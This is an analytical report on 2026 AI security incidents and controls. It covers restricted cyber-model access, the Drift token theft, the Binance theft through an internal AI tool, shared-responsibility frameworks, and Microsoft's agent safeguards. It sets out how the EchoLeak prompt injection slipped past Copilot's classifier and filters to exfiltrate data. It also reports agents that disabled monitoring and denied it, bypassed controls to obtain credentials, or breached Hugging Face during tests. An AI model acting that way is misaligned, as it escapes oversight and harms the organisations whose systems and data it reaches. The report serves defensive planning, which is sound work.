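Approval may lift some refusals but not others, depending on where they come from. OpenAI runs filters outside the model that can block a request, and the model itself is also trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the filters can block legitimate defensive work. As launched, Daybreak Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals in place. In OpenAI's own test of requests about advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak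 Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI got those figures by testing the kind of request that the Red tier is for, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful to an investigator. Its announcement gives no figure for how often the model refuses to decode a payload or explain a malicious script, which investigators would want to know. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so an approved responder who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol, unless their organisation also has Red. Anthropic's Defense Access covers its recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but still does not cover Fable. Both companies warn that approved users will meet some refusals.

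In most organisations, an administrator has to assign the access to particular staff or projects after approval before anyone can use it. In OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to turn Daybreak on before making a request. OpenAI says a change to a project can take about 15 minutes to apply. An approved organisation could therefore leave the access off in normal times and open it to its responders in about 15 minutes.

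Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. It waives this only for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and only for work on their own systems. It is also preparing an option for eligible customers to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, which could restore some of the privacy of a local model. OpenAI monitors use and requires participants to sign legal attestations. Its approval does not exempt them from data retention.

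Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, individuals can also lose access by changing their plan or switching off the extra account protection. To regain it, they must correct the problem, verify their identity again and wait for another review. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can use a recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours, which would be a serious delay during an incident.

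### The access that OpenAI removed in August 2026

In August 2026 some security researchers reported that OpenAI had revoked their access, and the company's help pages confirm this. OpenAI wrote that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and had removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue. "This was our error," it added, and asked some users to verify themselves again.

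In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user on OpenAI's forum described losing approved access after having it for more than a month. The user repeated the verification as asked but was found ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the decision. Another user lost access on 19 August, a day after working with the model. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still can't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

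OpenAI does not accuse these users of misconduct, and its apology concerns individual accounts, not organisations. Its help pages do not specify how many people lost access, or whether the fault had admitted people who did not qualify or shut out people who did. In either case, an investigator could lose access overnight and have nobody available with the authority to restore it.

Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, had warned in July against relying on exemptions. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote for SANS, a security training institute. The post-mortem recommends keeping a vetted open-weight model ready, much as companies pay a retainer to an incident-response firm, and rehearsing what to do when a hosted model refuses. This is good advice for an organisation that has the hardware and staff to run such a model, as Hugging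 Face did. The construction company with the email assistant probably doesn't have either.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried restricted access on a larger scale with Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too capable at hacking for general release. The partners included Apple, AWS, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) also names JPMorganChase and Nvidia. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* puts the membership at around 50 companies, plus the Pentagon.

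The partners mainly used the model to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, not to investigate attacks that had already happened. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Someone then had to check each finding and get the flaw fixed, often in software that belonged to neither the partner nor Anthropic. The project could therefore work only if partners were free to pass findings on.

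At first, Project Glasswing's partners had agreements that restricted them from sharing their findings. Security Boulevard describes them as barred from doing so. Anthropic replied that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and the agreements they signed included it. Their request is understandable, since a company has good reason to keep quiet about an unrepaired flaw in its product. The restriction was probably not total, because Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes partners exchanging information in the first weeks and working with outside parties to sort through the findings.

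In May, Anthropic relaxed its rules on what Project Glasswing partners may share. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners may now pass findings to other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press. Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* adds that they may also share tools and code. They must still follow responsible disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a repair, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. Tech Brew links the policy change to disclosure deadlines that were already running.

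For about a month, confidentiality terms limited companies' ability to warn others about flaws in software they all used. The partners had wanted those terms, but the organisations that needed the warnings were not party to the agreement. Access to the models has also widened since then. By October, Anthropic's ordinary verification scheme covered later Mythos models, and individual researchers could apply.

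### What an emergency arrangement would need

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages describe access that opens for an incident and closes afterwards. Much of what such access would require already exists, but the vetting has to happen before an incident. The July agents went from their first command to administrator access overnight, so even a two-day review would have been too slow. The provider would need to record in advance who may declare an emergency, which systems that person is responsible for and how to reach them by telephone.

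The provider would also need somebody on duty at all hours. The July agents were busiest on a Saturday, when noze counted 7,677 actions. A vetted organisation could switch on its access without help, but it would need the duty officer if the model kept refusing or an account was locked. OpenAI currently tells users to send support the error message and the request ID. In an emergency, the person who receives these details must have the authority to lift the block.

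Emergency access could reasonably expire after three days unless the victim asks for more time. It could also be narrower than today's tiers, allowing investigators to use the model to read evidence and write decoders but not to attack live systems. The model should have no internet connection or other means of acting, partly because attack logs contain text written by the attacker, which could include a prompt injection.

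An audit record would show who opened the access, which model they used and what they asked. The provider could use it to look for misuse, and the victim could later use it to show how its investigators reached their conclusions. But a complete record would also contain the stolen credentials. A sensible compromise would be to store the record under the victim's control and let the provider's reviewers see only the parts that a filter has flagged.

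The provider could run all this itself and would be the quickest at changing its own guardrails, but its systems may be involved in the attack. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for emergency access in the July incident, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack, and neither company would have known. This might have revealed the connection sooner, but a victim would want to choose when a possible suspect sees the evidence.

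A security firm could run the arrangement for customers that have no investigators of their own. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme in which approved partners use its cyber models in their work for clients. Anthropic allows a similar service if the firm's own staff operate the model and review any work the client receives. Approving each service takes about a week, so the firm has to apply before its clients need help. The construction company could then call a firm it already pays. This seems the most practical route for small organisations, while large platforms could deal with providers directly. A national cyber agency could vouch for victims that have no security firm, if it were willing to answer calls at night.

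Impostors are the main danger. An intruder who controls a company's email can send a request for help from the right address, with the right names and accurate details of a real incident. A request from Hugging Face's own messaging platform would have proved very little in July, because the agents held credentials for it. The duty officer should call back on the number recorded during vetting and ask the requester to log in with a physical security key. Short-lived API keys would also limit the damage if one were stolen. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys, even for Defense Access.

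These checks will sometimes fail, and they can't stop an approved employee who turns to crime. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* says its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An impostor who got three days of help reading logs would gain far less than one who could have the model write exploits. Keeping emergency access narrow therefore makes more sense than adding identity checks, since each extra check delays real victims.

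## Two company breaches through AI tools: Salesloft Drift and Binance

Human attackers carried out two other large breaches, unlike the one at Hugging Face, where the agents came from an AI provider's own tests. In both, an AI tool that a company used for ordinary work helped the attackers get further. In August 2025, intruders took data from customers of the American software company Salesloft, using access tokens held by its chat product, Drift. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of its internal AI tools to help them reach its engineers' computers. Salesloft's customers and partners had reason to argue over who was at fault because Salesloft was a supplier, whereas nearly everything that failed in the Binance breach belonged to Binance itself.

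### How the Drift tokens worked

Drift is an AI sales chatbot. Salesloft bought the business in 2024, and customers typically connect the chatbot to other systems to track their dealings with buyers, according to The Record. One of these systems is Salesforce, a widely used online database for customer records. After the customer approves the connection once, Salesforce issues an access token under a common standard called OAuth, and Drift presents the token whenever it needs a record. Salesforce checks that the token is valid but does not ask for a password, so anyone who copies the token can read whatever Drift could read. The intruders also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, according to The Hacker News (2025).

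From March to June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep their source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the systems on which Salesloft and Drift run. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and obtained the customers' tokens, Salesloft told CyberScoop. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers. On 9 August, they also opened a small number of Google mailboxes through a separate connection called Drift Email.

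Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since many companies would not disclose a breach unless they had to.

Several of the victims sell security products. SQ Magazine lists Cloudflare, Google and Palo Alto Networks, and Cyber Daily adds Zscaler. Their own products had little chance of stopping the theft, because the intruders used valid tokens to take the data from Salesforce and did not need to enter the victims' networks.

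Some of the harm extended to the affected companies' customers, who may never have heard of Drift. People who ask a company for technical help sometimes paste passwords or keys into the support ticket, and many companies keep their tickets in Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies searched the exposed data for such secrets and warned the customers concerned.

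### Who announced what

Salesloft confirmed a breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security firm Field Effect. By then the intruders had stopped exporting Salesforce data. Google's researchers described the scale of the campaign on 26 August. Salesloft initially believed the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. It then advised every customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised, as Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported.

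For eight days after Salesloft cut the Salesforce connections, customers with other connections had little reason to think they were at risk. One of them, the software company Elastic, received no notice that the breach had affected it but investigated anyway because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce records were untouched, but that the intruders could have accessed one email account through Drift Email.

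The parties' public positions agree on most of the facts but place the failure differently.

| Party | Public position | Where this places the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift; intruders had compromised the company's GitHub account | In a company account, outside the product |
| Salesforce | Disabled Salesloft's connections and removed Drift from its app store; on 7 September restored Salesloft's connection but not Drift's | In an outside supplier's app |
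| Google | Stolen Drift tokens gave access to customers' data; enquiries about the impact should go to Salesloft or its customers | In the tokens that Drift held |
| Elastic | Received no notification, checked its own systems and found one exposed email account | In the Drift Email connection |

Salesloft's position, which SecurityWeek reported, is accurate if "Drift" means the chatbot's own code. But the intruders took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, which Salesloft was also responsible for. Customers whose records were stolen have no reason to care which Salesloft system the intruders entered first.

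None of these positions addresses the ten days when the tokens worked. The intruders exported data in bulk from hundreds of Salesforce accounts, which a chatbot presumably would not normally do. Salesforce could see the requests, and customers could have given Drift access to fewer records or looked for unusual exports. Because Salesloft was so clearly at fault, neither Salesforce nor its customers had much reason to raise the subject.

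Google was a victim, ran one of the platforms that the intruders reached, and employed the researchers who told the public how far the theft went. Salesloft also hired Google's subsidiary Mandiant to find the cause. Mandiant traced the intrusion to Salesloft's GitHub account and was asked to check that Drift's systems were separate from the rest of Salesloft's. Its finding on that separation presumably made it easier for Salesforce to restore Salesloft's connection and leave Drift's off. In early September, Salesloft had still not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account, and CyberScoop wrote that the company was withholding other key details.

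### Whether the Drift breach was an AI incident

The intruders targeted the tokens Drift held, not its AI model, although the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* attributes the breach to a "third-party AI agent". The intruders never asked the chatbot for anything, so they didn't need a prompt injection and no guardrail could have stopped them. The theft would have gone the same way if Drift had been a plain contact form that held the same tokens.

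The breach counts as an AI incident if "AI system" includes the servers and tokens around the model, but not if it means the model alone. The wider definition is more useful for planning a response. A chatbot or agent becomes more valuable to its owner with every system it can reach, so the companies that sell them accumulate credentials for their customers' systems. After a theft, the customer has to revoke tokens and search its logs whether or not the attacker manipulated the model.

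The wider reading is misleading as a way to count how often models fail. A regulator that counted Drift as a model failure might ask for better guardrails, when the remedy was to store keys more securely and revoke them faster. An incident record could prevent this mistake by naming the component that failed.

### The theft from Binance

Binance published its initial findings on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which carries the Reuters report on them, traces the attack to June. An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that an advertisement had placed this version above the real one in search results. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer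 and changed the credentials, but the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

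On 29 October the hackers used one wallet developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's withdrawals. A transfer from a wallet normally needs a signature made with a private key, which is a secret code. The hackers did not need to steal a key, because they could submit withdrawals to a service authorised to sign them. In the column *AI & LAW*, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026) compares this to opening a safe without the key.

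In the first four minutes, the hackers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) quotes TRM, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, as saying that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Binance's staff received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop every transfer. They also had to revoke the authorisations that the hackers were using, which required building new procedures while the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

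TRM blamed a North Korean hacking unit known as TraderTraitor the same day, partly because the attack resembled the unit's earlier thefts. On 31 October the FBI also named North Korea, which denies it. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI published a list of the hackers' addresses and urged cryptocurrency companies to block transactions linked to them. Binance and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by 3 November.

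### What the hijacked tool was allowed to do

Very little is public about the AI tool. AsiaOne and Constantin both describe it only as internal, and neither names its underlying model or its permissions. The timeline shows that it helped the hackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, so it must have had access beyond a single user. Perhaps it could run commands on colleagues' machines, read a store of shared credentials, or put code where other engineers would run it. The hackers may have manipulated it with planted text, but they may equally have typed requests into it as the engineer whose computer they controlled, in which case it would have been working as intended on requests that appeared to come from an employee.

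Constantin writes in the opening line that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, which goes further than the timeline in the same article. The timeline mentions the tool on 20 October, when the hackers took over the two developers' systems. They attacked the wallets nine days later, using stolen credentials and a script.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). This might explain why the tool that the hackers used had so much access, but the article does not connect the two. Binance is now restricting staff to the information their jobs require and has invited three outside security companies to audit it.

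### Who blamed AI for the Binance theft

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop but not AI. In it, the company promises to cover all losses. Its findings of 3 November added that an AI tool was involved and included an apology, which began "This should not have happened". Binance did not blame a supplier in either statement.

Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who stepped down as chief executive in 2023, instead stressed to Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He repeated the point at the Oxford Union and put the number of hacks in the industry at three or four a day, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026).

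Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees with this explanation. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "It is that the victim did." Segal notes that none of the other steps required a model: a doctored software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it may gain from publicity about fake interviews, but the point about Binance's own AI does not help sell that product.

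The timeline supports Segal. No step in it required the hackers to have their own AI model, though they could have used one to write the malware or prepare the interviews without leaving any sign of it. Lee thought they had probably used AI hacking tools, but wrote before Binance published its findings.

Segal's explanation also leads to a different remedy. If the main problem was what Binance's own tool could reach, the company could have limited that access at any time, whereas it could do little about attackers' better tools except buy better defences.

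Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The hackers' known ways in were a doctored download and a fake employer's coding test, although the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software with little checking. Binance later found that the money left the exchange's own wallets. This does not support what Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, told Newsweek a day after the theft, that customers' security on their personal devices would have played a part in whether hackers targeted their wallets.

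### Which control failed, and who paid

In the Drift breach, the companies that could have operated a control were often not the ones that paid for its failure.

| Control that failed in the Drift breach | Party able to operate it | Party that paid | Evidence each held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the GitHub account | Salesloft | Salesloft and its customers | Salesloft and Mandiant: records of the intrusion |
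| Safe storage of access tokens | Salesloft | Customers whose data the intruders took | Salesloft: records of Drift's cloud environment |
| Limits on exports through a token | Customers and Salesforce | Customers | Customers and Salesforce: records of what left each account |
| Warning about all affected connections | Salesloft | Customers such as Elastic, which had to investigate without a notice | Salesloft: list of connections; Google: signs of the wider theft |
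| Keeping secrets out of support tickets | Customers and the people who wrote to them | The people whose secrets were in the tickets | Customers: text of the tickets |

For Binance, one company fills almost every row.

| Control that failed at Binance | Party able to operate it | Party that paid | Evidence each held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of untrusted downloads | Binance and its engineers | Binance | Binance: the infected computers; engineers: their contact with the fake recruiter |
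| Limits on the internal AI tool | Binance | Binance | Binance: the tool's settings and logs; the model's provider, if it was an outside company: the requests |
| Restrictions on who could run scripts against the signing service | Binance | Binance | Binance: the signing records |
| A quick way to revoke signing authorisations | Binance | Binance | Binance: internal alerts; TRM and other tracing firms: the transfers, visible on public ledgers |

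Binance appears in the third column because it promised to repay customers. Without that promise, its customers would have borne the harm from failures they could do nothing about, much as Salesloft's customers did.

### What an agreement would have settled

The clearest gap in the Drift breach was notification. Salesloft's customers needed a contract that obliged it to tell all of them within a day if tokens were stolen, and to list the systems each customer had connected. Elastic would then have known to check its email as well as its Salesforce records. The contract could also have required Salesloft to revoke all tokens as soon as it knew some were stolen. This would have temporarily disconnected customers who turned out to be safe and disrupted their chatbots, so Salesloft would have needed their consent beforehand. Under such a rule, the remaining tokens would have been useless by 20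 August, eight days before Google's wider warning, although the intruders would still have had the data they had already exported.

A contract could also have ended the argument over whether Drift itself was at fault by making the supplier responsible for every token it stores, whether a thief got in through the chatbot or through GitHub. Customers could have asked for the investigator's findings in the same contract. Instead, Salesloft decided how much of Mandiant's work to publish.

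Under any sensible division of duties, Salesloft was responsible for protecting its GitHub account, and intruders had access to it for months. This looks like negligence, although a fair judgment would depend on how they got in, which was still unknown in September 2025. The customers were also careless if they left working passwords in old support tickets.

Most of what went wrong at Binance was negligence. An exchange that holds billions of dollars should know in advance how to revoke a signing authorisation. Binance could have prepared this, and restricted its AI tool, without another company's permission. It had also been warned in June that somebody was studying its wallet team. Most of the money was gone in 20 minutes, which left little time for even a well-rehearsed procedure to work, so tighter permissions would have protected more than a faster response.

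Cooperation with outsiders helped after the theft. Binance said on 30 October that it had already worked with blockchain partners to freeze about $3 billion, slightly more than the later figure. These companies could act without first settling who was to blame, partly because anyone can follow the transfers on a public ledger. No public ledger tracked the stolen Salesforce records, and the intruders could copy them without leaving anything to freeze.

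If Binance's tool ran on another company's model, an agreement with that provider might also have mattered. Under a 30-day retention period, Anthropic's default in 2025, the provider would have deleted the requests of 20 October around 19 November. Lee recommends that contracts with AI suppliers specify when each side must report an incident, which records it must hand over, who fixes weaknesses and how they share damages. But Lee warns that a clause making the supplier responsible does not replace a company's own legal duties. Under Korean law, for instance, a company that hands personal data to an AI supplier must still supervise that supplier.

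Segal also proposes an agreement between a company and its staff, in which the employer promises in advance not to punish anyone who reports having fallen for a fake job interview. An engineer who suspects that an interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. Segal does not claim that an engineer at Binance kept quiet for this reason. More than a month may have passed there between the fake interview in September and the first use of the AI tool on 20 October, which would have been long enough to replace the engineer's laptop.

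## Proposals for dividing security controls between provider, security firm and customer

No agreement obliged Salesloft to warn all its customers about the token theft. In 2026 several industry bodies tried to write down such duties for AI products. They adapted the shared responsibility model from cloud computing to products that read text from strangers and act on it.

These proposals stem from a dispute over which weaknesses the provider is responsible for. In an April Security Boulevard article, an employee of a security company describes how the company's researchers reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false memories in an assistant. Almost every vendor replied that its security programme covered the model itself and that prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error were "out of scope",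 so it did not promise to fix them.

Some vendors call such attacks social engineering, which normally means tricking a person. The label is somewhat justified if an attacker persuades an employee to paste a harmful command into a chatbot, but much less so if the employee asks for a summary of their email and the assistant obeys white text that the employee never saw. Similarly, according to PointGuard AI, when researchers found structural problems in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside tools, Anthropic at first answered that developers were responsible for implementing it securely.

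### Three service types

The Security Boulevard article proposes dividing duties according to how the customer buys the AI, as cloud companies do. A customer may use a finished application, build its own product on a provider's development platform, or rent servers and run everything on them itself. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the Coalition for Secure AI approved in May, uses the same three categories, and so does Microsoft. The table combines the main points of all three proposals.

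| What needs securing | Finished application, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Development platform, such as AWS Bedrock | Self-run infrastructure, such as an open model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Provider secures it; customer chooses, tests and tunes it | Customer |
| Data | Customer decides what the application may read; provider encrypts it | Customer; provider encrypts it | Customer |
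| Identities | Customer grants and removes access; provider runs the login system | Customer sets permissions; provider supplies the identity system | Customer; cloud company controls access to its own infrastructure |
| Connected tools | Provider builds and secures them; customer configures them | Customer connects and secures them; provider supplies connectors | Customer |
| Monitoring | Provider watches the service; customer watches how its staff use it | Provider watches the platform; customer watches its own application | Customer; cloud company watches the hardware |

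The customer keeps most of the responsibility for data and permissions in all three columns. A construction company that buys a finished email assistant still has to decide whether the assistant may read the whole shared drive. If it builds the assistant on a platform, it also has to secure the connection to the drive and add its own safeguards against planted text. If it runs an open model on rented servers, it has to secure the model as well.

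Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. This advice is sensible for a company without security staff, and it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

### Where the published versions disagree

Different proposals can classify the same product differently. Security Boulevard's article puts "copilots" among the platforms, where vendor and customer share many duties. CoSAI and Microsoft class Microsoft 365 Copilot as a finished application, and Microsoft's compliance documents accept operational responsibility for the full application, including its plugins and safety systems. If a company builds an agent on a provider's model, the article classes the agent as infrastructure, whereas CoSAI would usually call it a platform. A contract that states only the service type therefore leaves many duties unclear, so it should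 name the component, such as the filter on incoming email.

CoSAI goes further and divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Each component should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work. For access management, the customer is accountable even where the cloud company operates the login system. In CoSAI's example of the leaking chatbot, the model's developer answers for its susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud company answers for keeping customers' systems apart. The application's developer answers for the guardrails and data access, and the organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying its data and having a response plan.

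CoSAI makes exceptions to the rule of one accountable party. Its framework assigns accountability for each kind of text that enters a model. The customer is accountable for what its users type, and the model's developer for built-in safety instructions. For documents that the system retrieves, the application's developer is accountable in a finished product and the customer on self-run infrastructure, but accountability is "shared" on a platform. A single accountable party would be most useful for retrieved documents, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The agent platform's provider and the application's developer also share accountability for the most autonomous agents.

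The framework's summary grid is also confusing because it marks the provider's side as "provider-managed" in all 20 cells, including those where the customer supposedly has full accountability. The detailed tables behind it are much clearer and are a better basis for a customer's contract.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) works at a finer level, listing individual controls in a spreadsheet with guidance for five roles: the model's developer, the company that runs a platform around it, the application's developer, the customer and the cloud company. The matrix marks whether each control typically belongs to one party or to several, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 controls and a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance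 Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix is the most useful of the three proposals for a purchasing department, because a buyer can ask about one control and demand evidence for it, but it is a lot of work for a company with 300 employees.

None of the three versions gives a security firm a role of its own. CoSAI lists eight kinds of participant and the Alliance five, while Microsoft divides duties between itself and the customer. The security firm presumably acts for the customer, so the customer's contract has to specify what the firm may do. Such an arrangement can easily leave gaps. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes outside firms that manage small companies' Microsoft systems. Microsoft secures the platform and the outside firm secures the company's account, but employees paste confidential data into public chatbots that neither of them manages,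 and the customer assumes the outside firm was handling this.

### EchoLeak and the limits of what a customer can do

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much customers depend on the provider of a finished application. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information, mainly the findings of Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request. Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions, but careful wording got past it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. It follows the email's instructions, puts the most sensitive details it can find into a web address and includes the address in its answer.

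Copilot's output filter removed ordinary outside links, but it missed a notation in which the address is written separately from the link text. Aim Labs used this notation for an image because the employee's browser or mail program loads images without a click. Another safeguard allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a preview service that fetched outside addresses on request. That service would have delivered the data to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

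Only Microsoft could repair this flaw, because customers could not change the classifier, the link filter or the Teams service. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft did not dismiss the report as user misuse, and it gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

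A customer could have limited what an attacker would get. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, so an attack through an employee with access to every bid and the payroll could expose both. Microsoft's security guidance recommends labelling sensitive files, blocking sensitive data in prompts and keeping audit logs of Copilot interactions. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. If Copilot never draws on a stranger's email to answer a question about internal projects, the attack fails. But the construction company bought its assistant partly to read suppliers' emails, and this restriction would make it less useful for that. The company could let the assistant summarise outside mail but block its access to the drive while doing so.

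Customers did not know they had a reason to set such limits until the fix was in place. An early public warning would also have alerted attackers to the flaw. Microsoft could perhaps have offered the restriction on outside email early, as a general precaution, without describing the flaw. A contract could let the provider recommend a temporary setting before it explains why.

The customer's own monitoring might not have helped either. Because of a similar flaw, ChatGPT's research agent could have sent data directly from OpenAI's servers, leaving no trace on the customer's computers. Fixing one flaw also may not prevent similar attacks later. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email and sent data out through a link, though the user had to click on it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

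### Microsoft's layered controls

Microsoft's president launched a policy framework, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, 2026), on 8 December 2026 with a blog post of the same name (Smith, 2026). The framework mainly calls for governments to test the most advanced models, but it also describes how companies should control their agents. It assumes that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing and proposes several layers of protection around it.

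Each agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. If an agent borrows an employee's login, no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee sent a file. The email assistant, for example, would have access to one folder under its own name, and a particular manager would be accountable for it.

Controls outside the model should enforce the limits on what an agent can do. A file server that rejects the agent's identity keeps it out of the payroll folder even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt not to open it. Zorz (2026), in *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions because their limits existed only in the prompt. Controls outside the model, including sandboxes, can also fail,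 so somebody has to test them. Guidance from Canada's AI safety institute, which Zorz also cites, identifies a misconfigured sandbox as the primary cause of seven out of eight documented containment incidents.

Microsoft also wants independently verifiable records, which someone other than the agent's operator can check for changes. Zorz reports that two OpenAI coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring connection in 2026, and that one of them denied it. An agent should therefore have no permission to edit its own logs. If a dispute is likely, a separate party should hold a copy, because the operator may also have a reason to alter the logs.

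The last layer is an external stop, which Microsoft calls a safety brake. It should be able to pause, isolate or terminate an agent whose failure would have serious consequences. The operator should have evidence that the brake runs independently of the AI, that the AI cannot override it and that it works under realistic conditions. A company that has not tested its brake may learn only during an incident how long a full shutdown takes. OpenAI was still shutting down versions of its research model more than a week after it began stopping the July tests.

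CoSAI gives more specific guidance on stopping an agent. The application's developer must build the stop mechanism, and the organisation using the agent must decide when to use it. For the most autonomous agents, the mechanism needs testing every month or after each deployment. CoSAI's example table allows five minutes to redirect an agent that approaches a limit, one minute to pause it after a policy breach and ten seconds to halt it after a safety violation. The incident commander has authority over the ten-second halt, but nobody can read an alert and decide in that time, so the commander would have to approve the rule beforehand and let software apply it.

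Microsoft's framework lists the company's own Azure SRE Agent, which helps customers keep cloud services running, among the year's control failures, because the agent bypassed controls to obtain credentials and stored them outside the intended process. Jaloza (2026), writing for Microsoft in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains the design choice behind the agent. Human review makes an agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials have the opposite effect. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the software around it.

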